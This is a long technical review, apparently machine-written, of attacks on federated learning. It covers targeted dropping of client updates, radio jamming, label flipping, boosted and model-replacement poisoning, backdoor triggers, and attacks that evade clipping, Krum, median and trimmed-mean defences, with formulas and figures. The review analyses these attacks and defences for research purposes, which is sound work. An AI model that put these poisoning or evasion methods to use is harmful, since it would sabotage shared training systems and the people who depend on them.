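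A precision of 0.3 hardly justifies the wait, since picking clients at random would already give 0.25. To reach 0.75, the attacker would have to rule out 40 of the 45 non-target clients. That would take about nine rounds without target clients, which would require more than 200 rounds of training in total. The averaging method reaches roughly this precision in 70 rounds on two of the three datasets, so it must get a good deal of information from rounds in which some target clients take part.

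### The experimental setup

Severi and colleagues used two image datasets and one text dataset.

| | EMNIST | FashionMNIST | DBPedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Handwritten digits | Images of clothing | Articles in 14 categories |
| Clients | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Target clients | 9, 12 or 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Examples per client | About 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Target class as a share of each target client's data | 50% | 60% | 60% |
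| Training rounds | 100 | 200 or 300 | 200 or 300 |
| Model | Two 2D convolution layers and two linear layers | Similar to EMNIST | Pre-trained word vectors, two 1D convolution layers and two linear layers |

A Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, determines how much of each non-target class a client holds. Each client the server picks makes two passes over its data. The experiments used class 0, 1 or 9 as the target.

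Every result is an average of four runs with different random seeds. The average of 11.75 clients in the next table, for example, means 47 correct identifications across the four runs. With so few runs, a gap of less than one client between two settings is weak evidence of a real difference.

### How many target clients the attacker finds

In these tests, the attacker selects as many clients as there are target clients. A real attacker would not know this number. If it guessed too low, some target clients could still contribute to training. If it guessed too high, it would block additional honest clients and be easier to notice.

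An attacker who selected k clients at random would find k²/n target clients on average, which the table gives as chance.

| Dataset | Target clients | Chance | Plaintext, round 10 | Plaintext, round 70 | Encrypted, round 10 | Encrypted, round 30 | Encrypted, round 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 9 | 0.81 | 5 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 5.25 |
| EMNIST | 12 | 1.44 | 8.25 | 11.25 | 2.75 | 3 | 5.25 |
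| EMNIST | 15 | 2.25 | 9.5 | 14 | 4 | 4.75 | 7 |
| FashionMNIST | 15 | 3.75 | 12 | 15 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 |
| DBPedia-14 | 15 | 3.75 | 13.25 | 15 | 7 | 10 | 11.75 |

The plaintext attacker does about as well as any attacker could. By round 10, the server has picked an average of 9.8 of the 15 target clients if there are 100 clients, and 12.6 if there are 60. The attacker had found 9.5 by then on EMNIST, 12 on FashionMNIST and 13.25 on DBPedia. The DBPedia figure is above the expected limit because the server happened to pick more target clients than usual in the four runs. The attacker seems to recognise most target clients the first time they take part. It found all 15 by round 20 on DBPedia and by round 50 on FashionMNIST, but still missed one on average on EMNIST at round 70.

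Under encryption, the attacker does much better than chance but makes many mistakes. With 15 target clients, it had found 47% of them on EMNIST by round 70, 73% on FashionMNIST and 78% on DBPedia.

Severi and colleagues start the encrypted dropping attack at round 30, partly because identification often improves slowly after that. On EMNIST, an average of 4.75 of the 15 clients that the attacker selects at this point hold the target class. Waiting until round 70 would raise that number to 7, but EMNIST training lasts only 100 rounds, so the attacker would have little time left to do damage.

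### Whether forgetting makes identification easier

The attacker found more target clients on FashionMNIST and DBPedia than on EMNIST, even though those two datasets are harder to learn. Chance explains some of the gap, because a random guess is more likely to be right among 60 clients than among 100. But after subtracting the chance result, the attacker still found 71% of the remaining target clients on DBPedia and 64% on FashionMNIST, compared with 37% on EMNIST.

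Severi and colleagues suggest that classes are more distinct in complex datasets, so the global model forgets the target class when no target client takes part in a round. The loss would rise sharply in those rounds, which would help the attacker rule out the clients that took part.

Other studies confirm that models forget in this way. In *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021), Lee, Jeong and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among clients. Accuracy on some classes often fell sharply from one round to the next. They traced this to training on the clients' devices, where the model adapts to the classes a client has and gets worse at those it lacks. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) found that how much a client's model forgets a class depends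 strongly on how many examples of that class the client has.

In *Flashback*, Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024) found that some knowledge also disappears when the server averages the clients' models. They measure forgetting in each round by adding up the drops in each class's accuracy and dividing by the number of classes, ignoring any gains. For example, if accuracy on three classes changes by +10, −6 and −3 points, round forgetting is (6 + 3)/3 = 3 points. Average accuracy across the three classes would hide this loss because it rose slightly.

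The evidence that harder datasets cause more forgetting is mixed. Lee and colleagues measured how far accuracy on each class fell from its peak to the end of training. When each client held two blocks of data sorted by class, the average fall was 0.20 on the digits of MNIST and 0.59 on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs. This fits the hypothesis. But with a different split, the fall was 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.32 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 31%, so there was less accuracy to lose.

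The explanation also fits poorly with how often target clients are absent. On FashionMNIST and DBPedia, only 4.2% of rounds have no target clients, or about three rounds in 70. On EMNIST with 15 target clients, 18% do, or about 13 in 70. If these rounds were the attacker's main source of information, it should have had more information on EMNIST. Forgetting could still help if the model also partly forgets the class when only one target client takes part. Rounds with one target client or none make up about 22% of the total on the two harder datasets.

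The setups differ in other ways that could matter. By round 70, the average client had participated about 12 times on FashionMNIST and DBPedia, but only seven times on EMNIST. The target class also made up a larger share of the target clients' data on the two harder datasets. Lee and colleagues found that forgetting on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.59 to 0.26 when each client held ten blocks of data instead of two, so the way the data is divided can matter as much as the dataset. Running EMNIST with 60 clients and a 60% target share would help separate these explanations.

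### Group testing and better ways to assign credit

Severi and colleagues compare client identification to group testing. A laboratory can save tests by mixing blood samples from several people. A negative result clears everyone in the group, while a positive one means testing the members again, separately or in different groups. A training round also gives one result for ten clients, but that result is much noisier, because the loss can rise even when a target client takes part and fall when none does.

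Better group-testing algorithms might therefore improve the attack, as Severi and colleagues point out. For example, the attacker could estimate all the clients' contributions together from all the rounds, instead of averaging each client's record separately. Pejó and colleagues describe this as a system of linear equations, with one equation per round and one unknown per client. Given enough rounds, this could remove the credit that client C in the worked example received only for taking part with A and B. After 70 rounds, the attacker would have more equations than unknowns with 60 clients, but not with 100. Pejó and colleagues nevertheless chose simple scoring rules because a client's contribution varies from round to round and the model improves more slowly as training goes on.

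Defenders can use group testing too. In *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023), the server arranges clients in overlapping groups and uses the groups' combined models to work out which clients are malicious. The server can choose the size and overlap of the groups to make this easier, whereas an attacker on the network has to use whatever groups the server's random selection produces.

### The examples the attacker needs

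The method depends on D* resembling the target clients' data. An attacker can easily collect images of handwritten digits or published text in a minority language, but would have far more trouble finding hospital records for a rare disease.

Even easily available examples may match the clients' data poorly. If D* contains Welsh news articles but the clients train on text messages, the loss may fall most when a client writes formally, and the attacker would rank the wrong clients highly. Severi and colleagues assume a representative dataset, and none of their listed experimental parameters varies its size or quality. The results above therefore show how well identification works when the attacker has suitable examples.

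The server also needs such examples if it runs the same algorithm to find useful clients and select them more often, but it can usually obtain them more easily. An attacker has to decide which class to damage before it can collect examples, whereas a server that wants to protect every class needs examples of all of them.

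## What dropping selected updates does to accuracy

An attacker who has ranked the clients must decide whose updates to block, how many clients to target, and when to start. Severi and colleagues compare their attack with two extremes, an attacker that picks its victims at random and one with perfect knowledge. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows some or all of the target clients from the start and blocks their updates in every round.

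### Random and targeted dropping

The table gives target accuracy at the end of training, which is round 100 for EMNIST and round 200 for the other two datasets. In every row, 15 clients hold the target class.

| Dataset and accuracy without attack | Clients blocked | Random | Perfect knowledge | Plaintext | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 80% | 5 | 82% | 66% | 74% | 78% |
| | 10 | 81% | 40% | 50% | 76% |
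| | 15 | 82% | 0% | 2% | 71% |
| FashionMNIST, 55% | 5 | 53% | 32% | 23% | 38% |
| | 10 | 53% | 9% | 3% | 13% |
| | 15 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| DBPedia, 53% | 5 | 54% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| | 10 | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 15 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dropping updates at random has little effect on accuracy. Blocking a quarter of the clients lowered target accuracy by five points on FashionMNIST and eight on DBPedia. On EMNIST, target accuracy rose by a point or two, which gives an idea of how much these averages of four runs vary by chance.

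The effect of blocking five selected clients under encryption depends heavily on the dataset. Target accuracy fell from 53% to 6% on DBPedia and from 55% to 38% on FashionMNIST, but only from 80% to 78% on EMNIST. The EMNIST drop is too close to chance variation to be clear evidence of damage.

### How a class can disappear while its examples keep arriving

Blocking 15 of 60 clients at random removes about four target clients on average. The remaining 11 or so target clients still make up 25% of the clients whose updates get through. Blocking five target clients lowers that share to 18%, and blocking ten lowers it to 10%.

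On DBPedia, the model got only 6% of the target-class examples right with five target clients gone, even though the class was still overrepresented in the training data. The target class makes up 60% of each target client's data. Removing the five clients lowers the target clients' share from 25% to 18%, which lowers the target class from 15% of all training examples to about 11%. Each of the 14 classes would have 7% in an even split.

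The loss of examples alone cannot explain this. Dropping 15 clients at random leaves about 11 target clients and 34 others, and target accuracy was 45%. Dropping five with perfect knowledge leaves ten target clients and 45 others, and target accuracy was 6%. The second case has only about one fewer target client, but many more clients whose training has nothing to do with the target class.

A likely reason is that those other clients push the model away from the class. Suppose each target client's update raises the model's score for the class by 4, and every other client's update lowers it by 1. If a quarter of the updates come from target clients, the average is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = +0.25. Random dropping leaves this unchanged on average. Once five target clients are gone, it becomes 0.18 × 4 − 0.82 × 1, or about −0.1, and the class loses ground in a typical round even though ten target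 clients are still contributing. (In a real model both effects change as training goes on, so accuracy may settle at a lower level instead of falling to zero.)

This would also fit the EMNIST results, where the target class starts with only 7.5% of the training examples, yet target accuracy was still 66% after a perfect-knowledge attacker had blocked five of the class's 15 clients. Training on other digits may do less harm to the model's accuracy on the target digit. Severi and colleagues offer the same idea, their forgetting hypothesis, to explain their identification results, but they do not test it separately here either.

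### When to start

The perfect-knowledge attacker starts in the first round, while the encrypted attacker starts at round 30 and has to undo what the model has already learned about the target class.

The delay made little difference on DBPedia. With five clients blocked under encryption, target accuracy fell from 19% at round 100 to 6% at round 200, no better than if the attacker had blocked five target clients from the start.

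On EMNIST, the attack became less effective as training continued. When only nine clients held the target class and a perfect-knowledge attacker blocked six of them, target accuracy was 1% at round 50 but 23% at round 100. The model was still learning the class from the three remaining clients, but more slowly. Training for longer might recover more of the lost accuracy, although the experiment stops at round 100.

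In the first table, the plaintext attacker did more damage than the attacker with perfect knowledge when each blocked five clients on FashionMNIST (23% against 32%) and on DBPedia (1% against 6%). The attacker with perfect knowledge knows which clients hold the target class, but not which of them help the model most. The plaintext attacker blocks the clients with the highest scores and can revise its list every round. That could explain the difference, though with four runs some of it could be chance.

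### How many clients to block

To avoid damaging other classes and alerting the operator, Severi and colleagues never block more clients than hold the target class.

Five clients out of 60 account for about 8% of the updates, close to the 5% or more that Avent and colleagues expect to go missing in normal operation. Fifteen account for 25%. But ordinary failures would not keep hitting the same five clients, so an operator who recorded each client's failures would be more likely to notice the attack than one who recorded only the total.

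Under encryption, blocking more clients helps only if the attacker can identify the ones that hold the target class. On EMNIST, blocking 15 clients instead of five lowered target accuracy only from 78% to 71%. The identification results imply that more than half of those 15 clients did not hold the class. An attacker with perfect knowledge came close to the same result, 66%, by blocking just five. Severi and colleagues found that blocking the wrong clients had minimal impact on the model, so mistakes waste effort but do not reveal the attack by lowering accuracy elsewhere.

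A class is easier to damage when fewer clients hold it. In the plaintext setting, blocking two-thirds of the target clients on EMNIST cut target accuracy from 80% to 50% when 15 clients held the class, from 78% to 33% when 12 did, and from 66% to 18% when nine did.

### The headline figure and the other classes

Severi and colleagues report that, in the plaintext setting, dropping the updates of only five clients reduced accuracy after 300 rounds on class 1 of DBPedia from 87% to 17%. With encryption, accuracy fell to 22%. In a separate test with secure aggregation, where the attacker has essentially the same information as with encryption, the same attack left accuracy at 32%. The difference between 22% and 32% probably reflects variation between runs, so the 22% is a rough figure.

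Severi and colleagues repeated the attack on three classes of each dataset, blocking 10 of the 15 target clients on EMNIST and five on the other datasets. They trained for 100 rounds on EMNIST and 300 on the others.

| Dataset | Class | No attack | Plaintext | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0 | 80% | 50% | 76% |
| | 1 | 96% | 79% | 94% |
| | 9 | 75% | 39% | 58% |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 47% | 36% | 39% |
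| | 1 | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| | 9 | 87% | 81% | 82% |
| DBPedia | 0 | 54% | 10% | 12% |
| | 1 | 87% | 17% | 22% |
| | 9 | 60% | 17% | 12% |

Encryption offers a good deal of protection on EMNIST but almost none on DBPedia. On FashionMNIST, the class matters more than what the attacker can see. Accuracy fell by at most two points for class 1 (trousers), which look like nothing else in the dataset. It fell by eight to 11 points for class 0 (T-shirts), which the model can easily confuse with shirts.

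The FashionMNIST figures also depend on when training stops. Without an attack, accuracy on T-shirts was 55% in the 200-round experiments and 47% in the 300-round ones. Blocking five clients under encryption lowered it to almost the same level in both, 38% and 39%, so the drop was 17 points with 200 rounds and eight with 300.

Overall accuracy fell by an average of 3.88% in the plaintext setting and 1% under encryption. The encrypted average is low partly because the attack often achieved little in that setting. On DBPedia, where the encrypted attack worked, overall accuracy fell by three or four percentage points. In the headline plaintext case, it fell from 96% to 91%. The damage to the target class alone would explain that drop.

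### An attacker who sees a third of the clients

An attacker who saw 20 of the 60 clients and blocked ten reduced target accuracy on FashionMNIST to roughly 31%, a relative fall of about 43.6%. An attacker who could see the encrypted traffic of all 60 clients and blocked the same number lowered it to 13%. The attacker who saw only 20 clients did about as much damage as one with perfect knowledge who blocked five target clients from the start.

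Severi and colleagues draw the visible clients from a Dirichlet distribution, and a larger value of its parameter, α_V, makes target clients more likely to be among them. The 43.6% figure assumes α_V = 2, and does not apply to an arbitrary set of 20 clients. It depends on how well the attacker's position on the network matches the location of its targets. An internet provider that served none of the target clients could observe a third of the system and still have no useful client to block.

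The visible group never changes, so an attacker who finds few useful clients in it cannot look elsewhere. A real attacker with access to several networks could do better.

### Jamming in both directions

Severi and colleagues only block messages from clients to the server. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Shi and Sagduyu (2022) simulated a radio jammer that could also block the global model on its way back to the clients. The ten clients were sensors learning to distinguish two ways of encoding data in a radio signal, BPSK and QPSK. Each client had 1,000 examples and took part in every round. Without an attack, the 14,626-parameter model reached 94.4% accuracy after 100 rounds, compared with about 50% for guessing.

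The jammer has a budget, which is the average number of clients it can attack per round. It may have to save energy or avoid detection. Shi and Sagduyu first gave it a budget of one and tried each client in turn, attacking either the uplink, which carries the client's model to the server, or the downlink, which carries the global model back. Five of the ten clients illustrate the results:

| Client | Accuracy of its own model without attack | Global accuracy, uplink jammed | Global accuracy, downlink jammed |
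|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.1% | 93.6% | 63.1% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 90.2% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 84.8% | 96.2% |

On the uplink, jamming did the most damage when it targeted clients 8 and 6, whose own models were the least accurate. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that such clients probably have unusual data that no other client can supply. The target client in Severi and colleagues' experiments is in a similar position.

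Jamming the downlink can do far more damage because the client keeps training its old model without the others' contributions and sends the result to the server, which averages it with the rest. An honest client's updates then hold the global model back. This depends on the protocol. If clients send only the change from a model they have just downloaded, as in Severi and colleagues' version, a client that misses the download should drop out of the round.

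Shi and Sagduyu conclude that a jammer should attack the downlinks of the clients with the most accurate models. Their results support this only weakly. Clients 4 and 10 had equally accurate models, but jamming client 4 cut global accuracy to 68.1%, while jamming client 10 left it slightly higher than with no attack. Only two of the five clients with the most accurate models were among the five whose downlinks were most damaging to jam, which is no better than chance.

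A real jammer could not measure the accuracy of each client's model, because it lacks the clients' data. Shi and Sagduyu therefore have it listen for three rounds, average the models it overhears, and measure how far each model is from that average. It treats distant models as inaccurate, so it jams the uplinks of the clients whose models are farthest from the average and the downlinks of those whose models are closest. Encryption would prevent this, because the jammer has to read the models. Shi and Sagduyu also suggest that a jammer could infer accuracy from how the sensors behave, such as whether they correctly give way to a signal that has priority.

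Limited to one client, this method reduced accuracy to 91.4% by jamming the uplink and to 63.1% by jamming the downlink. With two clients, it reduced accuracy to 87.3% and 60.5%, respectively. At both limits, jamming both directions at once reduced accuracy no more than jamming the downlink alone.

Shi and Sagduyu compare the 63.1% accuracy under the selected attack with 95.1% for a randomly chosen client, but the second figure matches the result for client 10 alone. Jamming one downlink gives an average accuracy of 85.7% across all ten choices of client. The selected attack is still much stronger than a random one, but the gap is about 23 percentage points, not 32. On the uplink, the same average is 91.4%, so the practical method did no better there than a random choice.

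A jammer also has to keep attacking the same clients. When it varied its victims, attacking up to two clients in a round but still one on average, the downlink attack reduced accuracy only to 93.5%. A single successful download seems to be enough to make a client's model similar to the others again. Reselecting victims every round also failed, leaving accuracy at 94.1%, because after the first few rounds the attack had distorted the models the jammer was comparing. Severi and colleagues' attacker also updates its list of targets, but it adds each new observation to a record that begins before the attack.

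Shi and Sagduyu then dropped their assumptions that every client sends a model each round and that jamming always succeeds. A jammer that knows some clients are too slow to send every round can save its budget for the rounds in which they do. With six of the ten clients sending every second round, an uplink attack with an average budget of four clients cut accuracy from 92.7% to 72.3%, while a simpler strategy left it at 93.4%. When jamming succeeded between 81% and 97% of the time, the jammer had to attack seven of the ten clients in both directions to bring accuracy down to 76.7%.

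### Packet loss, delays and larger models

These 2022 studies simulate small models, and neither accounts for TCP resending lost packets. In *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of packet loss using Flower, a widely used federated learning framework, and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They degraded the connection at the server, which affected every client equally.

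Losing up to 30% of packets had no effect, because TCP recovered them. With losses between 30% and 50%, accuracy fell by only 0.3%, but training took 220% longer. Above 50%, training failed. An attacker would therefore achieve little by discarding a modest share of a client's packets. Discarding packets at the server's connection risks stopping all training, which would be easy to notice. To block only certain clients, the attacker has to interfere with their connections individually.

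Training also failed when messages took more than five seconds in each direction, because the connections timed out before they were established. Mwanje and colleagues show that raising the timeout limits makes training more tolerant of delay.

They also shut down clients at random. The model's accuracy did not change significantly until 90% of the clients had failed, although training took 23% longer. This result is similar to Severi and colleagues' for random dropping, but more extreme. The dataset was easy, and the server was configured to continue with only a tenth of its clients.

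Random failures matter more when there are few clients and each has different data. In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise weeds from images taken at three sites. Site A had about ten times as many examples as site C, and site C had only two of the four classes. When site A took part in only a quarter of the rounds, accuracy fell by less than 15%. When site B or C was absent as often, it fell by less than 5%. Huang and colleagues also found that failed downloads did more harm than failed uploads at all three sites, which supports Shi and Sagduyu's finding with different data and without an attacker. However, the effect was much smaller, and losing uploads reduced accuracy by less than 4%.

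A test on Raspberry Pi computers comes closer to targeted dropping. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) removed two of ten clients, each the main source of examples for one class. Accuracy after ten rounds fell by 3.61% from a baseline of 56.09%. The two clients also held 31% of all the training data, so some of the loss may come from having less data rather than from losing those classes. The overall accuracy figure could also hide a much larger loss on the two classes. In another test, an attack with an intensity of 20% reduced accuracy by 9.18 points when the data was uneven and 4.80 points when it was even. At 40%, the losses were 10.04 and 6.50 points.

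In a synchronous system, jamming a client delays its update but doesn't remove it, so the model still learns from that client's data. When Shuvo and colleagues jammed a synchronous 5G system, the affected rounds took 5.5 times as long for a CNN and 7.6 times as long for an RNN, but final accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the undisturbed runs.

An asynchronous server applies each update as it arrives. When Shuvo and colleagues jammed a client in such a system, the model's loss rose. The CNN's loss recovered within a few updates of a short burst of jamming, but continuous jamming raised it 6.66 above normal. The RNN's loss kept rising for about 15 updates after a short burst ended, apparently because outdated updates were still affecting the model. It then recovered, and accuracy finished at 62.6%, compared with 62.8% without jamming. The system had only three clients and the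 tests did not target a class, so they do not show whether asynchronous training would make a class easier to erase.

There is still little evidence for larger models. *Robust Federated Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Networks with Unreliable Connections* (2025) studies connection failures while clients adapt an image model with 86 million parameters. In one setting, four clients share each pair of classes, which resembles the concentrated data in Severi and colleagues' experiments. But the model was already trained on a large collection of images, and the clients adapt it with LoRA, which changes only a small subset of its parameters. Both differences could make it harder, or at least slower, to erase what the model has learned about a class. The failures come from unreliable connections, so the effect of an attacker deliberately cutting off all four clients has yet to be measured.

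## What a compromised client can do

A compromised client can interfere with training in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples on the device and lets the ordinary software train on them. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. Data poisoning takes less skill, because the attacker doesn't have to understand or modify the training code, but unlike model poisoning, it can only produce updates that normal training on some dataset would produce.

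An attacker can use either method for an untargeted attack, which lowers accuracy on every class, or for a targeted one. A backdoor is a targeted attack that depends on a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The model misclassifies images that contain the trigger and classifies the rest normally, so an operator who measures accuracy class by class will miss the backdoor unless the test images include the trigger.

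### Flipping labels

The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping. To make a model mistake dogs for cats, the attacker relabels every dog on the device as a cat. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested this with 50 clients over 200 rounds, with the server picking five clients per round. They distributed the images evenly at random and averaged ten runs. The table shows how many percentage points target accuracy fell as the share of malicious clients grew.

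| Labels flipped | 4% malicious | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs to cats (CIFAR-10) | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Shirts to T-shirts (FashionMNIST) | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 |
| Trousers to dresses (FashionMNIST) | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |

The trousers class was hardly affected until almost a third of the clients were malicious. It was also the least affected class on this dataset when Severi and colleagues dropped updates. This suggests that a class that looks unlike the others is hard to damage by either method.

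The harm stayed within the two classes involved. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy on the other eight classes changed by at most 0.34 points in total. Accuracy on the class whose label the attacker falsely assigned rose by up to three points, because the model predicted that class more often.

When the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered quickly from label flipping and usually finished as accurate as an unpoisoned one. When they took part only after round 75, target accuracy rose and fell with the number of malicious clients in each round. The last round had the most effect on the final model, which recognised 57.5% of dogs if that round included at least one malicious client and 73.1% if it included none. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%.

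When an attacker controls five of 50 clients and each round selects five at random, about 58% of rounds include no malicious client, so the attack depends heavily on which clients are selected. Tolpegin and colleagues found that the attacker could improve its chances by making its clients available more often than honest ones late in training. Where at least 10% of clients were malicious, this could cut target accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

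### Boosting

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a single client could do much more by inflating its update. They trained a model on FashionMNIST with ten clients, all of which took part in every round. One malicious client aimed to make the model classify a particular sandal as a sneaker.

Data poisoning failed completely at this task, even when the malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to its data. Earlier work on training with all the data in one place needed only about 50 poisoned examples. In federated averaging, the server scales the malicious update down to a tenth and adds nine honest updates that counteract it.

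The attacker trained only on an image of a sandal falsely labeled as a sneaker, and multiplied the resulting update by ten to cancel the server's scaling. After three rounds, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still classified other images with good accuracy.

A server that looked at individual updates could have caught this attack in every round. Adding only the boosted update to the global model produced a model with much lower accuracy, and the update's distances from the honest ones were also unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had the attacker also aim to do well on its own correctly labelled data and stay close to the average honest update from the previous round. The attacker boosted only the part of the update that served the false label. If the server tolerated a ten-point drop in accuracy, this version passed the accuracy check in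 10 of 15 rounds. A refined version, which took ten steps towards the two added goals for every step towards the false label, passed both checks in almost every round.

The attacker can also account for the honest clients' next updates. Assuming that their combined update would resemble the previous one raised the model's confidence in the false label at round 2 from 63% to 82%. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried subtracting the expected honest update from the malicious one before sending it, but this made the attack less successful and disrupted training.

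### Model replacement

An attacker who boosts the whole update can, in principle, replace the global model with one they have trained. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues proposed this attack, called model replacement, at about the same time as Bhagoji and colleagues' work.

Let θ be the current global model and θ* the attacker's model. The malicious client sends β(θ* − θ), where β is the boosting factor. If the honest clients' updates sum to S, the server's averaging step gives

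θ_new = θ + (ηβ/m)(θ* − θ) + (η/m)S

The factor ηβ/m is the share of the distance to θ* that the malicious update covers. With η = 0.25 and m = 10, an unboosted update (β = 1) covers 2.5% of the distance. An update with β = 10 covers a quarter, and full replacement needs β = m/η = 40. With β = 80, the model would overshoot θ* by the full original distance, which would probably ruin it for every class.

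The last term is the honest clients' contribution. It is small near the end of training, when honest updates are small or largely cancel out, but earlier it can move the model well away from θ*. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that model replacement is therefore ineffective until the model has nearly converged. In the one-parameter example from the first section, client C sent −6.6 to move the parameter from 2.0 to zero. Of this, −6 was the required change of −2 multiplied by m/η = 3, and the other −0.6 cancelled the honest updates from A and B.

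An attacker can also spread the replacement over several rounds. If honest updates had no effect, each update with β = 10 would cover a quarter of the remaining distance, so three successive updates would cover 58% of the total. Four malicious clients could also replace the model in a single round by each sending an update with β = 10. If the server weights clients by dataset size, claiming a larger dataset works like raising β.

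### What clipping stops

The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each update. It measures an update U by its norm, ‖U‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its values. If the norm exceeds a limit c, the server scales the update down:

U_clipped = U × min(1, c/‖U‖)

For example, a boosted update with only two values, 6 and 8, has a norm of 10, so a server with a norm limit of 1 shrinks it to 0.6 and 0.8. The update still points the same way, but it moves the global model by 0.025 instead of 0.25. Raising β further doesn't increase this movement, because the server shrinks every larger update to the same norm.

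An unboosted poisoned update with a norm of 1 or less passes unchanged. If θ* is a distance of 1 away and nothing pulls the other way, 40 such updates would reach it. When the server picks ten of 60 clients each round, a single malicious client takes part in about one round in six, so it would need about 240 rounds, longer than many of Severi and colleagues' experiments. Five malicious clients would need about 48. In practice, honest clients that hold the target class pull the model back, so the attacker needs longer or may never reach θ*. This pull is weaker when there are few such clients.

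A clipping limit that is too low also shrinks large honest updates and slows learning from clients with unusual data, while a high one still leaves the attacker room to boost. Honest updates usually get smaller as training goes on, so a fixed limit leaves the most room for boosting in the late rounds, when Tolpegin and colleagues found that poisoning did the most lasting damage. Clipping also requires the server to measure each update separately, which basic secure aggregation prevents.

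### Robust aggregation and unusual honest clients

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot control. Suppose five clients send −6.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and only the first is malicious. The mean is −0.96. The median, taken separately for each parameter, is 0.3. The trimmed mean is also 0.3 if it drops one value from each end and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With n clients, of which at most f are malicious, it adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest total. Here it compares each update with its two nearest neighbours and also chooses 0.3.

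All three rules reject the attacker's value, but they also ignore an honest client's update of 0.9. If that client is the only one with examples of a particular class, the model may never learn the class. For that client, the defence has much the same effect as an attacker blocking its messages.

Uneven data also makes malicious updates harder to detect. When honest clients hold different data, their updates vary more, so an attacker can send a harmful update that is no more unusual than an honest one. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, measured this on FashionMNIST with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, making the data more uneven lowered accuracy only from 88% to 86%. With 20% of clients malicious, it lowered accuracy from 80% to 59%. A stronger attack, which adjusts its updates to the data in every round, reduced accuracy to 51%.

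Khan and colleagues also reviewed 50 papers that propose defences and found that many had used easy tests. About half used evenly distributed data, around 40% relied on simple attacks such as label flipping, and 30% tested only on MNIST. The dataset can determine the result. When 20% of clients attacked the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags large deviations, caught every malicious client on MNIST and FashionMNIST but none on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer.

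These rules can fail even with evenly distributed data if the attack is narrow enough. In Bhagoji and colleagues' test with one malicious client in ten, Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, with a boosting factor of only 2. Against the median, the attacker didn't need to boost, and the model gave the false label with nearly 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds. Both rules were designed to keep training from producing a bad model overall, so they can miss an attack that makes the model misclassify only one image of a sandal.

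### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most attacks on robust aggregation assume that the malicious clients share information and agree on what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an untargeted attack in which each compromised device works alone, using only its own data and the global models it has received. The device first trains honestly and obtains a result φ, then sends

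φ − μφ/‖φ‖

This moves the honest result a distance μ in the opposite direction. A larger μ does more harm but is easier to detect. To choose μ, the device looks at how far each parameter of the global model has moved in past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median of those changes and adds four times their typical deviation from the median. It then computes the norm of these values across all parameters. Mouri and colleagues reason that, after enough rounds, honest clients differ from one another by about as much as the global model moves in a round.

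The table shows how many percentage points of overall accuracy the attack removed when 20% of clients were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was between 80% and 95%.

| Aggregation or defence | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 55.3 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 19.0 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that keeps several updates) | 12.5 | 9.9 | 21.9 |
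| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

FLAME, a more elaborate defence against backdoors, did little better than plain averaging on two datasets and worse on FashionMNIST. FLTrust did best because the server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives less weight to updates whose direction differs from its own. The server may not have such data, however. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the trusted dataset towards some classes, FLTrust's accuracy on a dataset of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

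Severi and colleagues left out untargeted poisoning because they considered it detectable and thought existing defences could deal with it. These results challenge the second assumption. Detection may still be easy, since an operator would hardly overlook a loss of 20 points, but several of the defences do not prevent that loss.

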